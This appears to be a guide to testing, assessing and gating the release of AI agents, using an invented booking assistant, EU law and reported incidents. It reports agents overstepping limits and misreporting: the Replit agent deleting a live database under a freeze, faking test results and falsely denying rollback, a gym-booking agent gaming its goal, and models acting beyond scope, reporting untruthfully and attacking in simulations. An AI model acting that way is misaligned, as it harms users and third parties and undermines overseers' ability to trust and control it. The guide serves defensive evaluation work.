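In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent from the development platform Replit. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. According to Fortune (2025), a "code and action freeze" was in force when the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also produced fake test results and wrongly claimed a rollback was impossible, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

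Declaring a freeze on a copy of the system and then sending a delete command through the agent's own database account would have exposed the weakness. If the command works, the freeze is only an instruction to the model, and the system does not enforce it. Rehearsing a rollback would also have shown that the agent's claim was false.

The second accident affected someone who was not using the agent. A user in Australia wanted places in gym classes, and an AI assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve them further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre called the case an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the literal goal in a way that conflicts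 with the user's intention.

A test that checked only whether the user got a place would have counted this as a success. To catch the failure, the tester needs to set up a full class with an invented waiting list and compare every customer's records before and after the run. The booking platform could also be in the gym's position, since its customers may use their own agents. The developer should therefore check that the server enforces booking limits, whatever a customer's software requests.

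In the third case, *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant asked for a routine code review could not find its configuration file, so it collected the variables from the whole computer and leaked live passwords. Testers can check for this failure by removing the file, planting fake passwords in the computer's settings and searching the assistant's output for them.

Public reports of such accidents are becoming more common. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. Cyera links the rise to the spread of coding agents, so the higher count does not show that individual agents have become less reliable.

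### Average success and consistency

One successful trial is weak evidence that an agent is safe. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times across several models. Agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 92% of the time, and a tester would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

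Researchers use two measures for repeated runs of the same task: the chance of at least one success, which follows the same formula as for repeated attacks, and the chance that every run succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then over *k* runs

P(all succeed) = *p*^*k*

An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight. The first measure shows whether the agent can do the task at all, while the second matters more to a business that relies on the agent every day. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that many papers report only an average, which too often comes from a single run.

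An average can also hide different patterns of failure. Suppose one assistant fails at random on 10% of emails, while another fails only when a customer wants to split a booking, which happens in 10% of emails. Both have a 57% chance of at least one mistake in eight typical emails. The developer can make the second assistant dependable by sending split bookings to a person, but can't do the same for the first because there is no way to tell in advance which emails it will get wrong.

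Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference. For each task they calculate

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

and average the results. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

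### How consistent current agents are

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent changes airline bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers, while GAIA is a set of research tasks for general assistants. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. All the models often failed tasks that they could sometimes complete, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench, which is a reason to calculate refunds in ordinary code.

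The study used only 26 airline tasks and one harness per benchmark, and newer models have since come out. More recent results still show a large gap between occasional and consistent success. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to complete a task in all three runs instead of at least one.

*DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) tests whether agents know when to continue an analysis, change course or stop. On the tasks that required a change of course, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. At least one of those 11 failed these tasks on every attempt, so inconsistency does not fully explain the results. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent on the tasks where it should stop, getting each one right either every time or never.

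For the booking assistant, the developer could run 20 common requests ten times each, varying the wording as customers do. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were much more sensitive than others to rephrased instructions. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) suggests sorting tasks by whether they succeed always, sometimes or never. The assistant should not handle tasks that never succeed. Tasks that sometimes succeed need a redesign or a person. They are easy to miss because they may work in a demonstration. Even a task that succeeds ten times out of ten could still fail up to 26% of the time, by the same 95% bound as in the data protection tests, so tasks that involve money deserve more runs.

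### Injecting faults

The next step is to cause failures on purpose, a practice called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces it to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that caused failures in the company's live systems to check that those systems could cope. A small team should use its test copy instead, where a short program between the harness and the tools can delay, remove or change what the tools return.

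| Fault | How to create it | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing file | Remove the refund policy | The assistant asks the developer and does not search other folders |
| Timeout | Issue a refund but withhold the confirmation | The harness checks whether the refund went through before trying again |
| Stale data | Return last week's availability | The booking function checks live availability and refuses a full date |
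| Contradictory instructions | Supply two policies with different refund periods | No refund until the developer chooses |
| Partial response | Return only half of a customer's bookings | The assistant does not tell the customer that the others don't exist |
| Plausible wrong value | Add a zero to the price of a booking | The refund function refuses to pay back more than the customer paid |

The developer can first introduce each fault separately, then mix them at random. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that a fixed fault rate per step affects long tasks more. With a 10% chance of a fault at each step, a five-step task has a 41% chance of meeting at least one. The paper also tests every system with the same schedule of faults, so differences in the results are less likely to come from luck.

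Published results suggest agents cope much better with obvious errors than with wrong data. Most of the models Rabanser and colleagues tested did nearly as well with faults as without them. But their published procedure is fairly gentle. It triggers a fault in 20% of calls, then retries up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. This means 10.5% of the faults remain after all three retries, so the agent should see an error in about 2% of calls. Most of these errors are obvious, such as a timeout or a server error, and none is a wrong value that looks right.

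*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tests the harder cases by recording an agent's real tool responses, then running the agent again with one response altered by any of 12 kinds of fault, including out-of-date values. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used the wrong data and carried on, so a developer who watches only for crashes would miss them.

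A bigger model may not cope with faults much better. In 1,350 runs, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found that the larger of two open-weight models kept no more of its normal performance under faults than the smaller one. How the surrounding software handled errors seemed to matter more, though the paper calls that evidence suggestive. Tests of two related models can't show whether this holds for the strongest current models, but the booking developer can add checks to the refund function whichever model they use.

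### Runaway loops and spending caps

Some failures get worse the longer the agent runs. If a customer's mailbox sends an automatic "I'm on holiday" reply to every message and the assistant answers each one, the exchange could continue all night. Retries can also multiply. If the model, the harness and the mail library each try a failing operation three times, one request produces 27 attempts.

The harness should therefore limit steps, spending and time, and the model should be unable to raise those limits. A cap on each session would not stop the holiday loop, because the assistant starts a new session for every email. The developer also needs a limit on replies to each sender and a daily limit on total spending.

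A cap set too low will interrupt legitimate work. Rabanser and colleagues found that the computing used for the same task could vary widely between runs, and that many Claude and Gemini models took more actions on hard tasks. The developer can record the highest use in normal test runs and set the cap somewhat above it. They should then test caps of one, two and three tool calls, inspecting the database after each run. If any run leaves a customer with the old booking cancelled and no new one, the cancellation and rebooking need to become a single operation that either completes or has no effect.

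### Stopping, restoring and explaining

A stop control that works when the agent is idle may fail when it is busy. The developer can start a job that changes 500 invented bookings, send the stop command after the first 50, and count how many more change. Some may change because the harness reads new messages only at the end of a turn, or because the database keeps running a command it has already received. Queued emails may also still go out. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting "time to safety" and setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, so that a team can't lower its standard after seeing how the agent performed.

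Next, the developer restores the database from a backup and times the restore. If the platform backs up every night, a restore at six in the evening erases that day's genuine bookings as well as the assistant's mistakes. The agent's account should not be able to delete backups. Restoring the database also doesn't undo cancellation emails or completed refunds, so the developer needs a list of these to correct by hand. Recovery can be slow even for a large company. Cyera describes an agent at Amazon's cloud business that deleted and recreated part of a live system while troubleshooting, which caused an outage of about 13 hours.

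A rollback can destroy evidence too. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, says that a rollback also reverts the "AI conversation context". Before restoring anything, the developer should therefore copy the logs to a place where the agent cannot change them.

The developer can test the logs by giving them to someone who did not see the run and asking what the user requested, what the agent changed and which fault came first. The developer knows which fault they injected, so a wrong answer suggests a gap in the record. The agent's own explanation should not replace the logs because it can be wrong, as the Replit agent's false claim about rollback showed.

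### Stopping too often or pressing on

Graceful degradation means a system keeps its safe functions when others fail. If the booking database is down, the assistant can still acknowledge emails and explain the refund policy, but it should not promise anyone a date. The developer can test this by switching off the database, the mailbox and the model provider in turn. When the model provider is unavailable, ordinary code has to send even the acknowledgement. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend graceful degradation, and advise that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default.

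An agent that follows this advice too cautiously becomes useless, and frequent questions may teach the developer to approve without reading. One that presses on will finish more tasks and cause more accidents. If *q* is the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the cost of the mistake and *c* the cost of asking, asking is worthwhile when

*q* × *L* > *c*

assuming that the person would spot the mistake. If a question takes two minutes and a wrongly moved booking takes 20 minutes to fix, the assistant should ask when the chance of error exceeds 10%. For a mass cancellation that would take 20 hours to repair, the threshold is below 0.2%.

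*q* is hard to estimate. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings matched their average success better than older models' ratings did, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Fixed rules are safer for high-stakes actions, so bulk changes should always need approval, however confident the assistant is. For low-stakes, reversible actions, the developer can use the test runs to count unnecessary questions and mistakes that a question would have prevented, then adjust the threshold.

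## Assessing the effects on people

The rule for when the assistant should ask a person set the loss from a wrongly moved booking at 20 minutes, the time the developer needs to fix it. This leaves out the loss to the customer, which is much larger if they drive three hours to a guesthouse and find no room. If the developer counts the ruined trip as ten hours, *L* rises from 20 minutes to 620, and the assistant should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds about 0.3%, rather than 10%.

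An ethical impact assessment is a documented analysis of how a system affects people's rights, interests and opportunities, including those of people who do not use it. The team asks who gains from the agent, who suffers from its errors, who can object, and whether an agent should do the task at all. The earlier checks cover little of this, because MATRA rates each harm by the damage to the business and a DPIA starts from the use of personal data. An assistant that works poorly for Portuguese speakers, for example, could still pass both.

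UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a questionnaire in which the team first has to explain whether it considered options without an algorithm and why it preferred AI. For each possible harm, the team then rates how serious and how likely it is, whom it affects, how long it lasts and how far anyone can put it right. The team also records which cases would justify stopping the system at once and how long redress would take.

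For the booking platform, one such option is a web page where customers log in and change the date themselves. Ordinary code could handle most changes, with no model for an attacker to hijack. Some customers will email anyway, so the developer may still want the assistant, but for fewer requests.

### Five instruments compared

UNESCO wrote its questionnaire mainly for government officials who buy AI systems, though companies can use it too. The international standards body ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42005 to guide assessments of how AI systems affect individuals, groups and society. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), the guidance suits organisations of any size and accompanies ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI.

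Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire for federal departments. HUDERIA comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), describes HUDERIA as a non-binding method, adopted in November 2024, for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The fifth instrument is the fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act.

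| Instrument | Main steps | Trigger | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Describe the system, check that AI is proportionate, assign responsibility, plan consultation, then assess effects under each of UNESCO's principles | A plan to buy or build an AI system | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Decide when to assess, identify effects of foreseeable uses, document them, feed the results into risk management | The organisation's own decision | Voluntary |
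| Canada | Answer the questionnaire, obtain an impact level from one to four, apply the safeguards for that level, publish the result | A federal department automates all or part of an administrative decision | Mandatory for those departments |
| HUDERIA | Analyse the context, engage affected people, assess risks and impacts, plan mitigation, review | A government or organisation chooses to use it | Non-binding |
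| EU AI Act | Describe the use, affected groups, harms, human oversight and response | Certain deployers' first use of certain high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 |

Canada's questionnaire links answers most directly to consequences. A higher level brings stricter duties, such as outside peer review, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. A single score can hide who would be harmed, though. The UNESCO and HUDERIA methods focus more on affected people but leave more to the team's judgement. UNESCO's is the most practical for a solo developer because it is free and detailed, and UNESCO says the effort should be proportionate to the project.

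### The EU assessment and its new dates

The duty applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* limits it to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or set the terms of life and health insurance. It excludes systems for critical infrastructure. The deployer must describe:

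- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific harms they could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain

It must then send the results to the national market surveillance authority, and update the assessment if any of these elements changes.

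These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The changes entered into force on 27 July, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists by area, such as employment, education and public benefits, and this is the date that matters for the rights assessment. They will apply to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

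Systems on the market before the deadline can remain outside the rules as long as their design doesn't change significantly. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital and human rights groups, argues that this encourages companies to release systems early. For systems that public authorities use, the paper gives a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

The duty does not cover the booking assistant, because answering email about holiday bookings is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. An agent that helped a council decide who receives housing benefit would be covered. The booking assistant's developer can still use the six elements as a template.

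### People who never chose to deal with an agent

The gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list because of an AI assistant had never used the assistant. UNESCO's questionnaire includes a question on whether users can opt out of, challenge, correct or reverse a system's output. The assistant's user could have done all four, but the customer who lost the place could do none of them. A team assessing an agent should therefore answer that question separately for each affected group.

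People also can't object to an agent they don't know about. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that most of the 30 agents they examined do not disclose to users or third parties by default that they are AI. In the EU, providers have had to ensure since 2 August 2026 that people know when they are interacting with an AI system (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*). The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in its guidance, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, that the amendments did not postpone this duty.

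The duty applies to direct interaction, so it helps Ana, who receives the assistant's emails, more than her travelling companion, who may lose a room without receiving any message.

Agents can also spread one decision over several systems. Suppose Ana's AI agent writes that her weekend plans have changed. The platform's reader model classifies this as a cancellation, the booking function carries it out, the payment company issues a refund and the guesthouse's software resells the room. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents can come to rely on each other's outputs without checking them and treat invented results as true. Investigators may be able to use good logs to find the step that went wrong, but someone would still have to decide who is responsible for providing Ana with a room.

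UNESCO asks teams to name the person with ultimate authority over the system and whoever is responsible for each major part, including outside organisations. The platform should be responsible to Ana, whichever company's model misread the message, because she has a contract with the platform and it can find her another room.

### A short assessment of the booking assistant

The developer can start with the groups the assistant affects and how each could object under the first design:

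| Group | Likely gain | Error they could bear | Way to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers writing in English | Quick replies, even at night | A wrong change or cancellation | Reply to the email, which the assistant reads |
| Customers writing in other languages | Replies in their own language | More misunderstandings | The same, but the assistant may misread the complaint too |
| Travelling companions | Little | Losing a room without notice | None |
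| People waiting for a full date | Faster offers when a place opens | Losing their place to someone else | None, because they don't know |
| Staff at the guesthouses | Fewer routine calls | Facing guests whose booking has vanished | Call the developer |

The developer gains the most, in hours saved, and is the only person who can switch the assistant off. UNESCO asks who has the least power to influence the tool, and here it is the companions and the people on the waiting list. The waiting list is simple to protect. Ordinary code keeps the order, and the assistant has no function that can change it.

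Ana writes that she can't come on Friday unless late check-in is possible, and the assistant cancels her booking by mistake. A refund returns her money, and the booking is easy to restore at first. But on a holiday weekend the guesthouse may resell the room within hours, and the mistake is then almost impossible to reverse.

The one-hour delay in the earlier design relies on the developer to notice a mistake, but Ana is far more likely to spot this one. So the assistant should tell her immediately that the booking will end in 24 hours, explain how to keep it, and hold the room until then. This gives the guesthouse one day less to resell the room. If the guest is due within two days, the developer should confirm the cancellation with them personally.

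The platform could send the same notice to Ana's companion if it already has an address. If it doesn't, it can use Ana's notice to ask her to tell her companion, since collecting companions' addresses just for this would conflict with data minimisation.

**Unequal service across languages.** Suppose the assistant handles 95% of English emails correctly but only 70% of Portuguese ones. If 90% of emails are in English and the rest are in Portuguese, the overall success rate is 92.5%, and a team that checks only this figure will miss the gap. UNESCO's questionnaire asks teams to test a system with different groups, including language groups, and report any difference in accuracy.

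The developer can translate the same test requests into each language and have a fluent speaker check both the translations and the replies. If the success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ in separate samples of *n* requests per language, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

With 100 requests per language, the 7-point gap between rates of 95% and 88% could be due to chance, because the margin of error is about 8 points. With 400 requests per language, the margin falls to about 4 points. Using matched translations usually makes the comparison more precise. The customers are invented, so the test needs no sensitive data about real ones.

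If the gap is real, the assistant can restate the request in the customer's language and wait for confirmation before changing anything. The developer could instead handle those emails personally, but the service would still be unequal if these customers waited until the next day for a reply while English speakers got one in a minute. The test should therefore compare waiting times as well as accuracy.

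**A way to reach a person.** In the first design, the assistant answers complaints about itself. Every message should state that AI wrote it and give a separate address for the developer. Ordinary code forwards mail sent there, so complaints reach the developer even if the model misreads them or is offline. Guests arriving that day and the guesthouses need a phone number. Companions and people on the waiting list need a contact page that doesn't require a login.

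The developer must also have time to respond. If 2 of the day's 50 emails lead to such a request and each takes 10 minutes, the developer needs 20 minutes a day. Before release, the developer can ask a friend to send complaints at awkward times and record how long it takes to get a booking restored.

The developer should also show the plan to one guesthouse and a few customers, including one who writes in a second language. They may think of harms that the developer missed, though half a dozen people can't represent everyone. The developer should also make UNESCO's stop conditions concrete. For example, if any guest arrives to find that the assistant has cancelled their booking by mistake, the assistant goes back to drafting replies for approval until the developer has found the cause.

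### The paperwork criticism and the reply

A common criticism of impact assessments is that they change nothing because the people who write them want to launch the product. The Fundamental Rights Agency's report provides some evidence for this from 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts, conducted between summer 2024 and early 2025, about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical faults, and legal or business risks, and some also checked for bias. Nobody working on education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

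Many interviewees relied on human oversight as their main safeguard, but FRA warns that people tend to trust a system's output too much. Most of Anthropic's testers did so when they approved a dangerous command.

These interviews show that many organisations would be starting almost from nothing. They took place before the EU duty applied, so they are not evidence that compulsory assessments fail. The evidence on whether assessments work is even weaker. The agency found few examples of measures that demonstrably reduce risks to rights, and nobody can measure the effect of the EU assessment because it is not yet compulsory.

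A company may also avoid the assessment. The AI Act lets providers exempt a system in a high-risk area if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. Providers judge this themselves, and interviewees describing the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. Providers must still register the exemption, but EDRi points out that the 2026 amendments removed the providers' reasons for it from the public entry.

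The amendments also changed how the rights assessment relates to the DPIA. Previously, where the two overlapped, the rights assessment had to "complement" the DPIA. Now the deployer may refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA or copy them in. EDRi accepts this where the DPIA covers the same issue, but fears that some deployers will skip the issues it doesn't cover. Its paper argues that most organisations concentrate on data security in their DPIAs, and that some harms come from automation itself and not from personal data. EDRi and its partners campaigned against the amendments as a whole, so they are not neutral, but the concern is reasonable because harms such as the wrongly cancelled booking could happen even with perfect data security.

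The agency defends assessments but holds that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money, staff and expertise in fundamental rights. It reports that several interviewees expected the AI Act to help them build better systems and compete on equal terms. UNESCO wants the assessment to begin in the design phase, when changing course is still easy, and encourages governments to publish the result. UNESCO's stop conditions matter only if someone has the power to enforce them.

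The EU assessment meets these standards only in part. A deployer must finish it before first use but may start it after buying or building the system. The deployer must notify the authority, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval, consult the people affected or publish the full result. Canada's rules are stronger on publication and, at higher impact levels, on outside review.

Better guidance can help when assessments are poor because teams don't know which rights to consider. Some of the agency's interviewees asked for templates and training, and EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists a template among the European Commission's plans for 2026. Even a good template does little if a team would rather not find a problem, so outside review matters more as the pressure to launch grows.

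No regulator is likely to read the booking developer's assessment before launch, so the developer could ask another small-business owner to list possible harms before seeing the official list, then explain in writing any harm that only the outsider listed. Publishing the promised response time and the stop condition on the contact page would also let customers and guesthouses see when the developer has broken either.

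## Deciding whether to release

The developer now has a scored threat model, several sets of test results and an assessment of the effects on people, and must decide whether the assistant may answer real customers. A release gate is a point that a system may pass only if it meets stated conditions or someone signs an exception. A system that passes still carries some risk after the chosen controls are in place, and whoever approves the release also accepts this residual risk.

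### Conditions, owners and exceptions

The developer should write down the conditions for release before running the tests. Suppose 300 test runs with planted records produce one leak. With no written condition, a developer eager to launch can easily decide that one in 300 is good enough. If the written condition was no leaks, the developer has to repair the assistant, and anyone who wants a weaker condition has to argue for it openly.

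Some conditions can start from the amount of harm the platform would tolerate:

maximum error rate = tolerable harms per year ÷ actions per year

If the assistant handles five cancellations a day and the developer would accept one wrongful cancellation a year, the error rate must stay below 1 in 1,825, or about 0.05%. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 5,500 test runs with no wrongful cancellations. A developer who can't run that many should instead require a control that catches wrongful cancellations in time, such as the 24-hour notice to the customer, and test that control.

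The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to define who owns an agent's risk and who is legally accountable for it. The owner should be a named person who can switch the agent off. The agencies also advise using only components that the owner fully understands, so the owner should be able to explain the worst remaining harm before accepting it.

The owner usually wants to launch, so someone outside the product team needs the power to refuse. For a solo developer, that person could be the other small-business owner who reviewed the list of harms. The two can agree in advance to keep the assistant on the test mailbox until both have signed off on the release.

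A written exception states the missed condition, the reason, the temporary control, the person who accepts the risk and an expiry date. For example, if restoring the database takes six hours and the limit is two, the developer might launch with a 30-day exception and an extra backup at noon. After 30 days, the harness returns the assistant to drafting replies unless a restore has met the two-hour limit. Renewing an exception should require the same two signatures, or temporary exceptions will tend to become permanent.

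### A release gate for the booking assistant

| Check | Evidence required | Pass mark | If it fails | Basis of the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | Map compared with the running configuration | No unlisted tool, store or outward channel | Remove the part, or map it and rescore the threats | Judgement |
| Threat model | All nine impact scenarios, with a reason for each rating | No score of 6 or 9 | Add a control or drop the feature | Risk score |
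| Limits on the agent | Direct calls for Ben's booking from Ana's session | The booking function refuses every call | No release and no exception | Risk score |
| Third-party parts | Inventory with pinned versions and hashes | Nothing outside the inventory loads | Remove the part | Judgement |
| Data protection | DPIA, deletion test and 300 planted-record runs | No unresolved high risk, no leak, and no data left after deletion except what the DPIA allows | Keep real customers' data out, and consult the regulator if a high risk remains | Law, but the number of runs is judgement |
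| Attacks | 200 automated attempts per goal and a day of human testing | No attempt causes the harm | Return to the design | Risk score, but the number of attempts is judgement |
| Failure and recovery | 20 common requests run ten times each, plus fault, stop and restore tests | Every run correct, every fault handled safely, and a restore within two hours | Send that kind of request to a person, or repair the control | Judgement |
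| Effects on people | Sample messages, 400 requests per language and a trial complaint | An AI notice in every message, a gap between languages of at most 5 points, and a person's reply within an hour | Draft replies only for the affected group | Law for the notice, judgement for the rest |

The risk scores determine some of the marks because the scores depend on particular controls. Theft of customer records scores 3 instead of 9 only if a hijacked assistant can rarely get data out. If one call for Ben's booking succeeds from Ana's session, that rating is wrong and the score goes back to 9. Refusing to release at 6 or above is still a choice, and a more cautious developer could also require a second signature for every score of 3.

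Microsoft warns that security policy falls short when teams just tick off a list of requirements. This table could be misused in the same way, since a team can pass every line even if its map leaves out a channel. The outside reviewer should therefore examine the evidence directly and ask to watch the developer repeat one or two tests.

### Releasing in stages

Passing the gate doesn't have to mean full access on the first day. The agencies recommend a phased deployment in which access and autonomy increase step by step. The booking assistant could have three stages:

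1. **Read-only.** The assistant reads support mail, looks up the sender's bookings and drafts replies. The developer makes every change and sends every reply. The next stage requires 300 drafts in a row without a serious error, such as a wrong date or another customer's details.
2. **Reversible actions.** The assistant moves single bookings for verified senders and sends a standard confirmation. The platform holds the old date for a day so that the developer can undo a mistake. The next stage requires 300 correct changes in a row.
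3. **Wider access.** The assistant takes on more kinds of request, including cancellations with the 24-hour notice. Refunds and bulk changes still need approval.

At 50 emails a day, the first stage takes at least six days. If only ten of those 50 ask for a new date, the second stage takes at least a month. Counting results instead of days prevents the assistant from gaining more access after a fortnight in which it did very little.

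The first stage works only if the developer reads the drafts, and people grow careless when they approve many similar requests. A small program can occasionally insert a draft with a deliberate mistake and record whether the developer catches it. If the developer misses several, the 300 approvals are poor evidence.

Good drafts are also weak evidence of how an assistant will behave once it can act. The agencies advise testing agents at different levels of autonomy, so the developer should repeat the attack tests with the next stage's permissions before giving the live assistant those permissions.

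An agent should lose access more quickly than it gains it. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For instance, the harness could return the assistant to the drafting stage if it requests another customer's booking or makes more changes in an hour than it normally makes in a day. The stage setting must be stored where the assistant cannot change it.

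### What reopens the review

An approval covers the system that the developer tested. Some changes should reopen the review, though rarely all of it:

- A new model or model version: repeat the attack, leak, reliability and language tests.
- A new or updated tool: update the map, vet the tool and attack any new paths.
- A new data source: update the map, the threat model and the DPIA.
- A wider permission, or the loss of an approval step: rescore the threats and test the harness directly.
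- A new group of users, such as guesthouse staff: review the effects on people and the DPIA.
- An incident, or a published attack on a similar system: add it to the threat model and the tests.
- An expired exception, or a year without a review: go through the whole gate, since small changes add up.

Some of these changes happen without the developer doing anything. For example, a provider may point an existing model name to a newer version, so the harness should alert the developer when the version changes.

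Comparing each new version only with the last one can hide a slow decline. If the developer lets each new model lower the share of requests completed by up to 2 percentage points, five upgrades could take that share from 98% to 88% and all pass the test. The test therefore also needs a fixed minimum.

### How real gates have worked

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully.

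Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra used outside services for things beyond its task without asking permission. The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A team that measured only completed tasks might have seen an improvement.

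OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 shows that a release gate can stop a commercially important product. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came just before the company's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But Jackson objects to OpenAI making the decision at all, because it gains financially from having the best model on the market and competitors under the same pressure may choose differently. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

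Tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, support this concern. OpenAI had released it earlier in September. On the day OpenAI withheld its successor, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

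The US government has already influenced one release. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with official approval for each customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The advisers therefore can't refuse a release by themselves. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026 and that new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%.

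A model developer's gate has to cover more than an application team's, because the developer has to consider every use of the model, including deliberate misuse, and the danger can begin before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore divides its safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment. If a model fails, its developer can retrain it or slow its development. The booking developer can do neither, but can remove a tool, narrow a permission or choose another model.

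A model can also fail one gate and pass the other. The booking function would block much of the overreach that OpenAI saw in GPT-6.1 Astra, and logs kept outside the agent would expose false reports. A model that passed its developer's gate could still do great damage if it had a shell and the live database password. The booking assistant therefore needs its own gate, even when OpenAI or Anthropic has approved the model.

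Application teams seldom publish their release decisions. In one documented case, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code after its classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Because the evidence favoured release, the case doesn't show how the company would have responded to a bad result.

### Law, standards and certificates

A law binds everyone within its scope. A standard is an agreed set of requirements that is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. A certificate records an outside auditor's finding that an organisation met a standard.

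| Instrument | Kind | Date | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and its UK version | Law | Already applies | A DPIA where processing is likely to put people at high risk |
| EU AI Act, notice of AI | Law | Since 2 August 2026 | People must know when they are dealing with AI |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Law | Since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
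| EU Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | Law | From 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers design, develop and maintain secure products |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Standard | Available now | Baseline security requirements for AI models and systems |
| UK code of practice on AI cyber security | Voluntary code | Available now | Security practices for AI systems |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary framework | Available now | A structure for managing AI risks |
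| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Voluntary certificate | Available now | Evidence about how an organisation manages AI |

The baseline from ETSI, a European standards body, comes closest to covering an agent's security, though the agencies describe the relevant standards as immature. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system, so a certified company could still release an agent with far too much access.

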